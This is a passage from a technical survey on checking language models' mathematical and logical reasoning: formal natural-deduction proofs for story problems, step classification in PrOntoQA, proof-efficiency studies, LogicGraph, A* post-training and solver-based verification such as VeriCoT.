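| 1 | ∃v₁ (Owner(v₁, Alice) ∧ Measure(v₁, 3) ∧ Apples(v₁)) | first premise |
| 2 | Owner(v₁, Alice) ∧ Measure(v₁, 3) ∧ Apples(v₁) | ∃-elimination, 1 |

Lines 3 to 8 break down the second premise, "Bob has 2 more apples than Alice". They introduce e₁ for the comparison and r for the set of 2 apples, then collect the facts that the next axiom requires.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
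|---|---|---|
| 3 | ∃e₁ (ComparisonAdd(e₁) ∧ Source(e₁, v₁) ∧ Target(e₁, v₂) ∧ Time(v₁) = Time(v₂) ∧ ∃r (Arg(e₁, r) ∧ Measure(r, 2) ∧ Apples(r))) | second premise |
| 4 | line 3 without ∃e₁ | ∃-elimination, 3 |
| 5 | ∃r (Arg(e₁, r) ∧ Measure(r, 2) ∧ Apples(r)) | ∧-elimination, 4 |
| 6 | line 5 without ∃r | ∃-elimination, 5 |
| 7 | Arg(e₁, r) ∧ Apples(r) | ∧-elimination, 6 |
| 8 | ComparisonAdd(e₁) ∧ Arg(e₁, r) ∧ Apples(r) | ∧-introduction, 7 |

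Lines 9 to 13 obtain a container for Bob. The axiom in line 9 implies that every comparison of apples has a target, a set of apples with some owner o and size q.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | ∀e ∀r (ComparisonAdd(e) ∧ Arg(e, r) ∧ Apples(r) → ∃v ∃o ∃q (Target(e, v) ∧ Owner(v, o) ∧ Measure(v, q) ∧ Apples(v))) | axiom |
| 10 | line 9 for e₁ and r, without ∀e ∀r | ∀-elimination, 9 |
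| 11 | ∃v ∃o ∃q (Target(e₁, v) ∧ Owner(v, o) ∧ Measure(v, q) ∧ Apples(v)) | →-elimination, 8 and 10 |
| 12 | Target(e₁, v₂) ∧ Owner(v₂, Bob) ∧ Measure(v₂, n) ∧ Apples(v₂) | ∃-elimination, 11 |
| 13 | Owner(v₂, Bob) ∧ Measure(v₂, n) ∧ Apples(v₂) | ∧-elimination, 12 |

Lines 14 to 21 contain the arithmetic. The comparison axiom turns the facts about e₁ into an equation, but →-elimination first requires all of the axiom's conditions.

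| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | the comparison axiom | axiom |
| 15 | ComparisonAdd(e₁) ∧ Arg(e₁, r) ∧ Source(e₁, v₁) ∧ Target(e₁, v₂) ∧ Measure(v₁, 3) ∧ Measure(v₂, n) → 3 + 2 = n | ∀-elimination, 14 |
| 16 | Measure(v₁, 3) | ∧-elimination, 2 |
| 17 | Measure(v₂, n) | ∧-elimination, 13 |
| 18 | ComparisonAdd(e₁) ∧ Arg(e₁, r) | ∧-elimination, 8 |
| 19 | Source(e₁, v₁) ∧ Target(e₁, v₂) | ∧-elimination, 4 |
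| 20 | everything before the arrow in line 15 | ∧-introduction, 4 and 16–19 |
| 21 | 3 + 2 = n | →-elimination, 15 and 20 |

The last two lines replace n with 3 + 2 and restore the "there is", which gives the formula for "Bob has 3 + 2 apples".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Owner(v₂, Bob) ∧ Measure(v₂, 3 + 2) ∧ Apples(v₂) | =-elimination, 13 and 21 |
| 23 | ∃v₂ (Owner(v₂, Bob) ∧ Measure(v₂, 3 + 2) ∧ Apples(v₂)) | ∃-introduction, 22 |

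### What a strict checker would reject

The first problem is in line 3. This line is a premise, so it has to make sense before the proof begins, but it contains v₁ and v₂ without a quantifier for either. Line 2 introduces v₁ as a witness, but no earlier line introduces v₂.

Line 3 also contains no owners, so it would be the same formula if Carol, not Bob, had 2 more apples than Alice. Bob's name first occurs in line 12, as the witness for the unknown owner in line 11. A witness needs a new name, but "Bob" already refers to someone in the story. If we replace "Bob" with "Carol" in lines 12, 13, 22 and 23, the same steps reach the conclusion that Carol has 5 apples, even though the story never mentions her.

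Line 12 also reuses the name v₂ from line 3, so only n, of its three witnesses, has a new name. Line 11 implies that the comparison has some target with an owner and a size, but not that this target is v₂. An axiom that each comparison has only one target would establish that it is v₂, but the owner would still be unknown.

The other faults are smaller.

| Line | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The paper cites only line 7, which does not contain ComparisonAdd(e₁). | Cite line 4 as well. |
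| 9 | Opedal and colleagues print the matching axiom for transfers but omit this one "for brevity". | Write the axiom out. |
| 15 | The printed comparison axiom gives 3 + r = n, which adds a set to a number. | Use the repaired axiom, which adds the size of r and has Measure(r, 2) as a further condition. |
| 20 | The repaired axiom needs Measure(r, 2), which the proof dropped in line 7. | Take it from line 6. |
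| 22 | =-elimination replaces the left side of an equation with the right, but n is on the right in line 21. | Turn the equation around first. |

The last repair needs no new rule. We get 3 + 2 = 3 + 2 by =-introduction, then use line 21 to replace the first 3 + 2 with n, which gives n = 3 + 2. The Lean community's *Natural Deduction for First Order Logic* notes that all the rules for equality follow from two, one for a = a and one for substitution.

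Line 3 can be read charitably as part of a larger formula. MathWorld converts a whole graph into one formula, in which v₁ and v₂ keep the same meaning throughout. If MathGAP prints two pieces of such a formula as separate premises, the meaning of v₁ and v₂ is clear. But the whole formula already identifies Bob as the owner of v₂, so the proof does not need lines 9 to 13.

### A repaired derivation

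The graph for this story has a container for Alice's 3 apples, a container for Bob's unknown number and a comparison arrow between them. The following proof starts from the formula for the whole graph and uses five new names as witnesses: s for Alice's set, t for Bob's set, k for the comparison, n for the number and d for a set of 2 apples.

```
1   the formula for the whole graph                    premise
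2   | Owner(s, Alice) ∧ Measure(s, 3) ∧ Apples(s)
    | ∧ Owner(t, Bob) ∧ Measure(t, n) ∧ Apples(t)
    | ∧ ComparisonAdd(k) ∧ Source(k, s) ∧ Target(k, t)
    | ∧ Time(s) = Time(t)
    | ∧ ∃r (Arg(k, r) ∧ Measure(r, 2) ∧ Apples(r))      assumption
3   | ∃r (Arg(k, r) ∧ Measure(r, 2) ∧ Apples(r))        ∧-elim., 2
4   | | Arg(k, d) ∧ Measure(d, 2) ∧ Apples(d)           assumption
5   | | ComparisonAdd(k) ∧ Arg(k, d) ∧ Source(k, s)
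    | | ∧ Target(k, t) ∧ Measure(s, 3)
    | | ∧ Measure(t, n) ∧ Measure(d, 2)                 ∧-rules, 2 and 4
6   | | (line 5) → 3 + 2 = n                            ∀-elim., repaired axiom
7   | | 3 + 2 = n                                       →-elim., 5 and 6
8   | | 3 + 2 = 5                                       arithmetic
9   | | n = 5                                           =-elim., 7 and 8
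10  | | Measure(t, 5)                                   =-elim., 2 and 9
11  | | Owner(t, Bob) ∧ Measure(t, 5) ∧ Apples(t)       ∧-rules, 2 and 10
12  | | ∃v (Owner(v, Bob) ∧ Measure(v, 5) ∧ Apples(v))  ∃-intro., 11
13  | ∃v (Owner(v, Bob) ∧ Measure(v, 5) ∧ Apples(v))    ∃-elim., 3 and 4–12
14  ∃v (Owner(v, Bob) ∧ Measure(v, 5) ∧ Apples(v))      ∃-elim., 1 and 2–13
```

Bob's name now comes from the premise, so the trick with Carol no longer works. Because the formula in line 12 contains none of the five witness names, we can move it out of both subproofs.

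In a longer problem, the proof should stay inside the subproofs until the final answer. Line 14 gives Bob's number of apples but omits the time at which he has them and the connection to the set t. If Bob then eats an apple, the next step needs both the time and the connection.

A separate formula for each sentence may suit a checker that takes a solution one step at a time. The second formula would then have to name both owners and have its own variable for Alice's apples. But the two formulas might then be about different sets of her apples. Alice could have a set of 3 apples that makes the first true and a set of 10 that makes the second true, in which case Bob has 12. The uniqueness axiom, which allows an owner only one container of a given kind at a given time, rules this out if both sentences are about the same time.

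### Deriving the transfer rule

The comparison rule has a single line of argument, but the transfer rule has to rule out an alternative. Suppose Alice has 7 apples, Bob has 4, and Alice gives him 3. Let s be Bob's apples before the gift, t his apples after it, k the transfer and d the 3 apples that change hands. When we apply the transfer axiom to these, →-elimination gives an "or" formula:

∃z (Owner(s, z) ∧ Owner(t, z) ∧ Recipient(k, z) ∧ Partition({d, s}, t))

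∨ ∃z (Owner(s, z) ∧ Owner(t, z) ∧ Sender(k, z) ∧ Partition({d, t}, s))

In the first case, the new apples are the old ones plus the gift. In the second, the old apples are the new ones plus the gift, as if Bob had given 3 apples away. ∨-elimination requires us to reach the same conclusion from both cases.

The first case leads to the answer we expect:

1. The sets d and s are different. If they were the same set, the partition would have only one part, so t would equal s. But t is one step later than s in time, so they cannot be equal.
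2. Different parts of a partition do not overlap, so d and s have no apples in common. Together they make up t.
3. By the axiom for adding sizes, t has 3 + 4 = 7 members.
4. Bob owns t, so he has 7 apples.

The sizes 3 and 4 would also be enough for the first of these steps, but the argument based on time still works if Bob starts with 3 apples and receives 3 more.

The second case has to end in a contradiction:

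1. Call the witness w. Then w owns s and is the sender.
2. Bob also owns s. If a container has only one owner, w is Bob, so Bob is the sender.
3. According to the story, Alice is the sender. If a transfer has only one sender, Alice is Bob.
4. Alice and Bob are different people, which is a contradiction. By ¬-elimination, anything follows, including that Bob has 7 apples.

This case uses three assumptions that a human reader would hardly notice: a container has only one owner, a transfer has only one sender, and "Alice" and "Bob" name different people. The last assumption needs a formula, Alice ≠ Bob, because two names in first-order logic may stand for the same object. MathGAP draws most of its characters from a list of 52 names, which would need 1,326 such formulas, one for each pair. Without any of these assumptions, the second case gives 4 = 3 + n, so the premises imply only that Bob ends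 up with 7 apples or 1.

The argument also requires the story to have a sender. If Bob finds the 3 apples under a tree, there is no sender, and the proof needs the axiom that nobody is both sender and recipient of the same transfer, which also repaired Will's story. This axiom works for Alice's gift too. The proof then reaches a contradiction as soon as it shows that Bob is the sender, so it no longer needs unique senders or distinct names.

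For Alice, the two cases are reversed. Her old apples consist of the ones she has now and the ones she gave away, so her old set has 3 + n members. It also has 7 members, and a set has only one size, so 3 + n = 7. She therefore has 4 apples left.

### Rates and induction

MathGAP leaves out rates, so it did not have to derive a rule for them. Deriving one takes more than the rules of natural deduction and the meaning axioms. For Lansing's 25 schools with 247 students each, the rate axiom and the fact that a set has only one size give 25 non-overlapping groups of 247 students.

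One way to finish is to name the groups and add them one at a time, which takes 24 additions. Before each addition, the proof must show that the next group shares no students with any earlier group, which means covering 300 pairs of groups in total.

The other way is to prove a theorem for any number of groups, namely that any n sets of size q, no two of which overlap, have n × q members in total. We can prove this for every whole number n by induction, which needs only two premises, that the theorem is true for 0 and that its truth for any n implies its truth for n + 1. Checking 0, 1, 2 and so on separately would need infinitely many premises, as explained in Pfenning's notes.

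1. For n = 0 there are no sets and no members, and 0 × q = 0.
2. Assume that the statement is true for some n, and take n + 1 sets. Set one of them aside. By the assumption, the other n have n × q members in total.
3. The set we put aside overlaps none of the others, so it does not overlap their union. By the axiom for adding sizes, all the sets together have n × q + q members, which is (n + 1) × q.
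4. By →-introduction and ∀-introduction, truth for any n implies truth for n + 1. By induction, the statement is true for every n.

In the Lansing problem, applying ∀-elimination to the rule with n = 25 schools and q = 247 students per school gives 25 × 247 = 6,175 students. The proof would be the same length for 25,000 schools. The rule also covers problems in which the number of groups is unknown, such as the one about Will's toys.

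A theory of arithmetic adds induction to the basic rules of logic, usually as a separate axiom for each statement someone might want to prove. A checker therefore needs these axioms, or a library of theorems already proved with them, before it can accept a solution to an ordinary multiplication problem.

### How long the proofs become

Some of the 14 lines in the repaired comparison proof still combine several steps. Line 5, for example, uses the two rules for "and" many times. If each step may apply only one rule once, and each "and" joins only two formulas, grouped from the right, the proof takes 45 steps, where a person would write "3 + 2 = 5, so Bob has 5 apples." Of the 45 steps, 20 take "and" formulas apart, 8 build new ones, 12 remove quantifiers and 5 do everything else.

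This count treats 3 + 2 = 5 as a single step. A basic theory of arithmetic builds numbers up from 0 by adding 1, and defines addition with two axioms: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Proving 3 + 2 = 5 takes three uses of these axioms, and proving 101 + 131 = 232 takes 132. According to the Lean community textbook, there is "generally nothing interesting to be learned" from such calculations. Practical systems calculate sums with a faster method.

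A nonlinear MathGAP problem of depth 6 has a proof with 63 rule applications. If each took 45 steps, the full proof would have about 2,800 steps. But the comparison derivation does not depend on anything particular to Alice, Bob or the numbers 3 and 2, so we can prove the rule once as a theorem about any two owners and any two numbers. Each later use then takes only a few steps. Each kind of thing still needs its own version of the theorem, as with some of the meaning axioms. A checker with these theorems could accept MathGAP's one-step rules directly.

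Writing out the proof of a rule also shows when the rule fails. Suppose Alice and Bob share a basket of 10 apples. A natural way to record this is cont(Alice, 10, apple) and cont(Bob, 10, apple), and MathGAP's part-whole rule would then give them 20 apples together. A proof from the axioms would stop at the axiom for adding sizes, which applies only to sets that do not overlap. Completing the proof would require assuming that no apple has two owners, which the story contradicts.

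A proof does not have to break every line of a solution into primitive steps. *ProofGap* (2026), a test of formal reasoning in mathematical analysis, stays close to the steps that textbook authors write. It divides solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 small formal claims, about nine per exercise on average, and asks models to prove each claim separately. At that level of detail, "Bob has 3 + 2 = 5 apples" would be a single claim.

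## Comparing a model's steps with a known proof

A program that generates a problem from its proof also provides the facts, the rules and at least one correct proof for checking a model's reasoning. MathGAP's problems come with this information, although its experiments scored only the final answers. Other studies have used similar information to examine every line a model writes.

### Sorting steps into types

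*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions that a program generates from small classifications. In one question, the model must decide whether Fae is not herbivorous, given that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals and Fae is a cat. The reference solution goes from "cat" to "carnivore" to "not herbivorous".

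Every reference proof uses a single rule of inference. For example, the rule derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". In natural deduction, this inference takes one use of ∀-elimination and one of →-elimination. The sentences come from a simple grammar, so a program can use the grammar in reverse to turn each sentence of a model's chain of thought into a formula.

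The program then classifies each step. A step is valid if it follows from earlier lines, and strictly valid if the single rule is enough to derive it. It is atomic if it takes only one application of the rule. It is misleading if its premises are in the reference proof but its conclusion is not.

| What the model writes | Type of step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. So Fae is not herbivorous. | strictly valid, atomic, correct | This is the reference proof. |
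| Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a mammal. So Fae is a mammal. | strictly valid, atomic, misleading | The conclusion is true but does not help to answer the question. |
| Fae is a cat. So Fae is not herbivorous. | strictly valid, not atomic | The model skipped "Fae is a carnivore". |
| Every cat is not herbivorous. | broadly valid | This joins two general statements, which takes an extra rule. |
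| Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid | This reverses "every cat is a carnivore". |

By this definition, only the first step of each departure from the reference proof is misleading. If the model then infers "Fae is a vertebrate" from "Fae is a mammal", that step is not misleading, because its premises are not in the reference proof. The number of misleading steps therefore measures how often the model leaves the proof, regardless of how many steps follow each departure.

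A proof is correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the facts to the conclusion, so an invalid step off that path doesn't make the proof incorrect. The strictest standard accepts only steps like those in the first row. Looser standards also accept steps that skip a line or need the extra rule.

Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, early OpenAI models that are now outdated. The models were good at individual steps, even when the classification was fictional or contradicted the real world. Their main weakness was planning. When several valid steps were available, they sometimes chose a misleading one, which often led to an incomplete proof and a wrong answer. They made this mistake much less often when the classification matched the real world, so knowledge of actual animals apparently helped them choose.

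The share of correct answers tracked the share of correct proofs fairly well when proofs were allowed to skip lines, but poorly under the strictest standard. Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability. However, their questions include extra sentences that block shortcuts to the answer, so the conclusion may not apply to tests without such sentences.

In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (2023), Saparov and other colleagues extended the dataset to more rules of natural deduction. They gave four language models simple worked examples and then asked for more complex proofs. The models could combine several rules in one proof but had difficulty with proofs longer than the examples. They also needed examples of proof by cases and proof by contradiction, both of which rely on temporary assumptions.

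### Story problems as logic programs

Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, applied the same idea to story problems. They wrote each problem as a logic program, which is a set of facts and rules for deriving new statements. A computer can find what follows by repeatedly applying the rules and adding the conclusions to the facts.

The rules resemble those of MathGAP but add rates and numbered times. "Alice has 3 apples" becomes cont({alice}, 3, apple, 1), where the final 1 is the time. The owner is a set of people, so a total for Alice and Bob is written cont({alice, bob}, 8, apple, 1). A transfer leads from one time to the next, and a separate rule carries a statement forward if no transfer affects it. That rule solves the frame problem, which the MathWorld formulas left unsolved.

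The generator also chooses numbers that keep the facts consistent. For example, if Ryan has 5 cats and Andreas has 7, Eleanor cannot have 3 more than each of them.

Each statement has its own list of possible English sentences, and no sentence is on two lists. A program can look up which statement a sentence expresses if the model uses the expected wording. The prompt contained five worked examples to encourage that wording. Opedal and colleagues checked the program's output by hand for 20 solutions from each of two models and found that it had handled 99.2% of the statements correctly for each model.

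The generator adds irrelevant facts by building extra proofs with other conclusions and mixing their facts into the story. Earlier tests added a single irrelevant sentence to each problem. Here the irrelevant facts can combine with one another, so a model can reason correctly for several steps without getting closer to the answer.

### A valid step that leads nowhere

Suppose a story contains these six facts, and the question is how many apples David has:

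- Alice has 5 apples.
- Charlie has 4 apples.
- Bob has 3 more apples than Alice.
- Emma has 2 more apples than Charlie.
- David has 2 more apples than Bob.
- Frank has 7 pears.

A model might write the following solution.

| Line | What the model writes | In the shortest proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice has 5 apples. | yes |
| 2 | Bob has 3 more apples than Alice. | yes |
| 3 | So Bob has 5 + 3 = 8 apples. | yes |
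| 4 | Charlie has 4 apples. | no |
| 5 | Emma has 2 more apples than Charlie. | no |
| 6 | So Emma has 4 + 2 = 6 apples. | no |
| 7 | David has 2 more apples than Bob. | yes |
| 8 | So David has 8 + 2 = 10 apples. | yes |

The answer is right, and a proof checker with the arithmetic rules would accept every line. But line 6 is useless, because nothing about David depends on Emma.

Opedal and colleagues define the efficiency of a model's proof as the number of statements in the shortest proof divided by the number in the model's. For the solution above, this is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. Because a model may repeat an irrelevant fact only to dismiss it, Opedal and colleagues also calculate efficiency for derived statements alone. The solution above derives three statements, two of which are necessary, so its efficiency on this measure is 67%.

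Many other studies measure efficiency by counting tokens, but a high count can mean that a model took unnecessary steps or that it described the right steps at length.

The comparison checks the model's statements but not its reasons for them. In the earlier flawed solution about Alice and Bob, "Bob has 5 apples" would match the reference proof even though the model's reason for it was wrong.

### The effect of irrelevant facts

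The experiments used 500 base problems, whose shortest proofs have 2 to 13 steps. Some versions added one irrelevant fact, and others added three groups of irrelevant facts. Each version had a control problem with the same number of facts, all needed for the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Base problem | One irrelevant fact | Control | Three irrelevant groups | Control |
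|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 | 43.4 | 48.4 | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 50.1 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

With three irrelevant groups, Llama's accuracy fell by 24 points, while on the equally long controls it fell by about 13, so length explains only part of the loss. The models usually did better on the controls, even though the controls require longer proofs. One exception was Llama with a single irrelevant fact. QwQ-32B, unusually, did better on the controls than on the shorter base problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between 97.6% and 98.6% is within the margin of error.

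The irrelevant facts hurt the model's performance more when they resembled the question. If the question is how many telescopes Bernhard has, irrelevant facts might concern other people's telescopes, Bernhard's binoculars or the telescopes of Bernhard's student. The next table shows efficiency for derived statements on problems that had three irrelevant groups and that the model answered correctly.

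| Model | No overlap | Same kind of thing | Same owner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 50.3% | 63.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3% | 40.1% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.1% | 63.8% | 72.2% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 67.7% | 77.3% | 67.8% |

In the last column, roughly a third of the statements that DeepSeek-R1 derived were unnecessary, although it answered nearly all the problems correctly. More than half of Llama's statements were unnecessary. Llama's proof matched the shortest one exactly in only 15 of 500 problems without overlap and in none with both kinds of overlap.

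These percentages are approximate. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did not keep to the expected wording, so for them the program matched only arithmetic expressions, with about 94% to 95% accuracy. The definition of efficiency also assumes a complete proof, so a model that leaves out necessary statements can seem more efficient than it is. Llama wrote only about 85% of the statements in the shortest proof, and Qwen about 74%.

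Opedal and colleagues also replaced questions such as "How many drones does Yanick have?" with instructions such as "Show that Yanick has 5 drones". Llama's efficiency without overlap fell from 71.8% to 57.6%, although knowing the answer in advance might seem to help a model plan. The researchers had expected lower scores because story problems in the training data rarely take this form.

Detours are not logical errors, and some exploration is normal when a reader cannot yet tell which facts matter. But in these stories, a model could avoid most detours by working backward from the question. The number of apples David has depends on Bob's, and Bob's depends on Alice's, so a model working backward would not need to consider Emma. The models instead made their statements in an order closer to a depth-first search from the facts, which follows one line of inference to its end before starting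 another. Opedal and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

### Valid routes outside the reference

A model may find a correct proof that differs from the one in the answer key. A check that only compares the two will penalize good reasoning.

PrOntoQA largely avoids this problem because each question has only one proof under its single rule. The looser standards allow skipped lines and the one extra rule. A valid step that needed another rule would count as invalid, but Saparov and He report finding no such steps in the models' output.

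For story problems, Opedal and colleagues proved that each generated problem has exactly one shortest proof. The example with David and Emma shows the main idea. Emma's 6 apples could help us find David's number only if we had a statement connecting them, such as "David has 4 more apples than Emma". The generator never includes such a statement between a relevant person and an irrelevant one. We could derive it with the difference rule, but only after finding David's number, so the irrelevant facts cannot provide a shortcut.

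This result depends on the list of rules, and people may prefer smaller steps. One problem in the paper asks how many parrots Eddie has. Pieter has 14 parrots left after giving some away, Dennie has 15 more than Dianna, and Edgar's lead over Pieter is the same as Dennie's over Dianna. The reference proof reaches Edgar's total, 14 + 15 = 29, in one step. Llama first wrote that Edgar has 15 more parrots than Pieter and then added 15 and 14. The extra line is correct and makes the solution easier to follow, but the reference proof does not contain it because it cannot be derived from the rules before Edgar's total.

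In the same solution, Llama also worked out that Rahel has 122 keys, Winnah has 53 packets and Imogene has 151 crayons. These conclusions are unnecessary because the question is about parrots, but an efficiency score alone cannot distinguish them from a helpful intermediate line.

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created problems that each have several proofs. In one example, Emma can enter a vault because she has the right PIN, because a scanner recognizes her fingerprint or because a guard escorts her. An answer key with only the PIN proof would not help judge a solution based on the escort.

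LogicGraph has 900 problems with 2 to 19 known proofs each. Two proofs count as different if they rely on different minimal sets of premises. A set is minimal if it entails the conclusion but would not if any premise were removed. The generator works backward from the conclusion and builds several branches that support it. It gives each new premise a fresh symbol unless two branches are meant to share it, so that no unplanned proof can arise. A language model then turns the symbols into a story, and the solver Prover9 checks every inference and tests whether the premises are jointly consistent.

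A language model translates each step of the evaluated model's solution into a formula, and Prover9 tests whether the cited premises entail it. Prover9 also tests whether the conclusion follows from all the premises the solution uses. Neither test needs a reference proof. The list of known proofs is used only to count how many of them the evaluated model found.

The combined method agreed with the human judges, four of the paper's authors, on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of proofs. Language models that judged the solutions directly, with a reference proof, agreed with the human judges on at most 87.2% of steps and 83.9% of proofs. In one case, a model concluded that an area was controlled without citing the rule that connected this to the facts. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

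The prompt asked each model for as many independent proofs as possible.

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Valid share of the proofs it wrote | Share of known proofs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1% | 90.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91.2% | 76.9% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking version | 88.0% | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 50.8% | 17.9% |
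| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 6.0% |

Gemini found 70% of the known proofs when a problem had two to four, but only 48% when it had eight or more. Some models also presented the same proof several times in different words. On a problem with four proofs, o3 wrote several solutions that all relied on the same premises.

Models with low scores may still have been able to solve the problems. A step fails if the model leaves out a premise, even one that any reader would supply, so the test measures explicitness as well as logic. Wu and colleagues found that missing premises were one of the most common errors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both wrote the stories and translated the solutions, which may have favored models that write in a similar way. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

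### Training models toward shorter proofs

The shortest proof can also guide training. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to write complete proofs. Any valid proof counted as correct, even if it differed from the reference, and the shortest proof mattered only for efficiency. A mistake in a necessary step made the whole proof wrong.

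The training used A*, a search algorithm from 1968. Applied to proofs, it keeps a list of derived statements that it has not yet used and always takes up the one with the lowest value of

f = w + h

Here w is the depth of the statement's proof, and h estimates how many more levels of proof the goal requires. If h is always 0, the search does not use the goal and becomes Dijkstra's algorithm. If h is exact, the search goes almost straight to the goal. The researchers also used a rough estimate based on which rules could lead to the goal, without checking whether all the rules' premises were available.

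One of the paper's examples shows how a search can include a useless step. The goal is to prove that Gary is quiet, given that he is nice.

1. Gary is nice, so he is furry.
2. Gary is nice, so he is smart.
3. Gary is nice and furry, so he is cold.
4. Gary is cold, so he is quiet.

The proof does not need step 2. Opedal and colleagues measure efficiency in two ways. The shortest proof has three steps and this one has four, so its efficiency by steps is 75%. Both proofs use the same three statements as premises (Gary is nice, furry and cold), so its efficiency by statements used is 100%. A* keeps the number of statements used low, while the number of steps is closer to the length of the text.

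The models first learned to imitate written records of searches. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them in one of several ways: for correctness alone, for correctness with few steps, or for correctness with low A* values. The A* reward for a correct proof amounts to

r = 2^(1 − x/x*)

where x is the sum of the f values of all the statements used as premises and x* is the same sum for the search that A* carried out. A proof that matches the search gets a reward of 1, and one with twice the sum gets ½. An incorrect proof gets 0. (The formula in the paper has a sign error that would double the reward instead of halving it.) The reward can exceed 1 if the model finds a more efficient proof than the search did, so the model is not tied to the reference.

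The tests used short logic problems from ProofWriter, like the one about Gary, and longer ones from DeepRD with many more branches to explore. Before training, the two Llama models solved almost none of them. After training, the larger one reached at best 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency on ProofWriter. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, reached 79.6% accuracy and 94.3% efficiency with worked examples in its prompt. The comparison favors the Llama models because they had trained on more than 9,000 problems of the same kind.

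Rewarding correctness alone produced the most accurate models on ProofWriter, while the other rewards produced more efficient proofs. Efficiency scores cover only correct proofs, so a model that solves fewer problems may look efficient partly because it solves the easier ones.

On DeepRD, models that imitated searches with the exact estimate produced efficient proofs but had low accuracy. Imitating Dijkstra's algorithm gave the highest accuracy of the three kinds of search, even though its records contained many unnecessary steps. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the exact estimate is hard to learn when there are many branches. A record of a perfect search shows which branch to take but contains few examples of exploring a wrong branch and then continuing elsewhere.

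## Checking free-form steps with solvers and proof checkers

MathGAP generates a proof along with each problem, but most questions people ask language models come without one. There are two main ways to check the reasoning anyway. One is to translate each step the model wrote into a formula and have a solver test whether it follows. The other is to have the model write its reasoning in a formal language, so a program can check it directly.

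In the first approach, the solver tests both the claim and its negation against the premises, which can give four results.

| Premises and claim | Premises and negated claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | The premises entail the claim. |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | The premises contradict the claim. |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | The premises leave the claim undetermined. |
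| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | The premises contradict one another. |

*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes the first three results. The fourth matters because contradictory premises entail every claim. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write their own input for Z3, therefore counts a claim as entailed only if the premises are satisfiable.

### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

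*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to ordinary prose, including answers to legal and medical questions. The method starts with no established formulas and processes the model's steps in order.

1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, an input language for Z3 and similar solvers. It reuses names and predicates from earlier steps and declares new ones only if it needs them. If it still has no usable formula after several attempts, the step gets the label "untranslatable".
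2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas contradict the step. If they do, the step gets the label "contradiction" and does not join them.
3. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the step. If they do, the step joins them.
4. If they do neither, the language model suggests missing premises from the question, an accompanying document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these and discards any that conflict with the established formulas. If the step now follows, the premises and the step both join the established formulas. Otherwise the step gets the label "ungrounded".

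A language model can then judge whether the document supports each added premise attributed to it, and whether each added common-sense premise is acceptable in context. A chain of thought passes only if every step passes.

In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. One reasoning step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This does not follow from the formula for his birth year, because no premise yet connects birth years to ages. The language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step then follows, because 2023 − 2005 = 18.

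Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", but their formulas leave that claim undetermined. The added premise only limits Charlie's age to 18 or less, so he could be 10 or 17. A contradiction also requires the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus 1, which would make Charlie 17 or 18.

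### VeriCoT on the Alice and Bob problem

Suppose Alice has 3 apples, Bob has 2 more than Alice, and a model writes the four steps below. Let a and b be the numbers of apples Alice and Bob have, and let f be the number of pieces of fruit they have together.

| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice has 3 apples, and Bob has 2 more than Alice. | a = 3 ∧ b = a + 2 | follows after the same facts are added from the problem |
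| 2. So Bob has 5 apples. | b = 5 | entailed |
| 3. So Alice has more apples than Bob. | a > b | contradiction |
| 4. So together they have 8 pieces of fruit. | f = 8 | undetermined without further premises |

Because step 3 does not join the established formulas, they stay consistent, and the mistake cannot make later steps pass.

Step 4 needs two unstated premises. "Apples are fruit" gives f ≥ a + b, so Alice and Bob have at least 8 pieces of fruit, but they might also have pears. Adding "They have no other fruit" gives f = a + b, and the step follows. Most readers would accept the second premise in a story problem, but they might not in a dispute about a fruit delivery. VeriCoT lists the premises in its output so that a person can decide whether to accept them.

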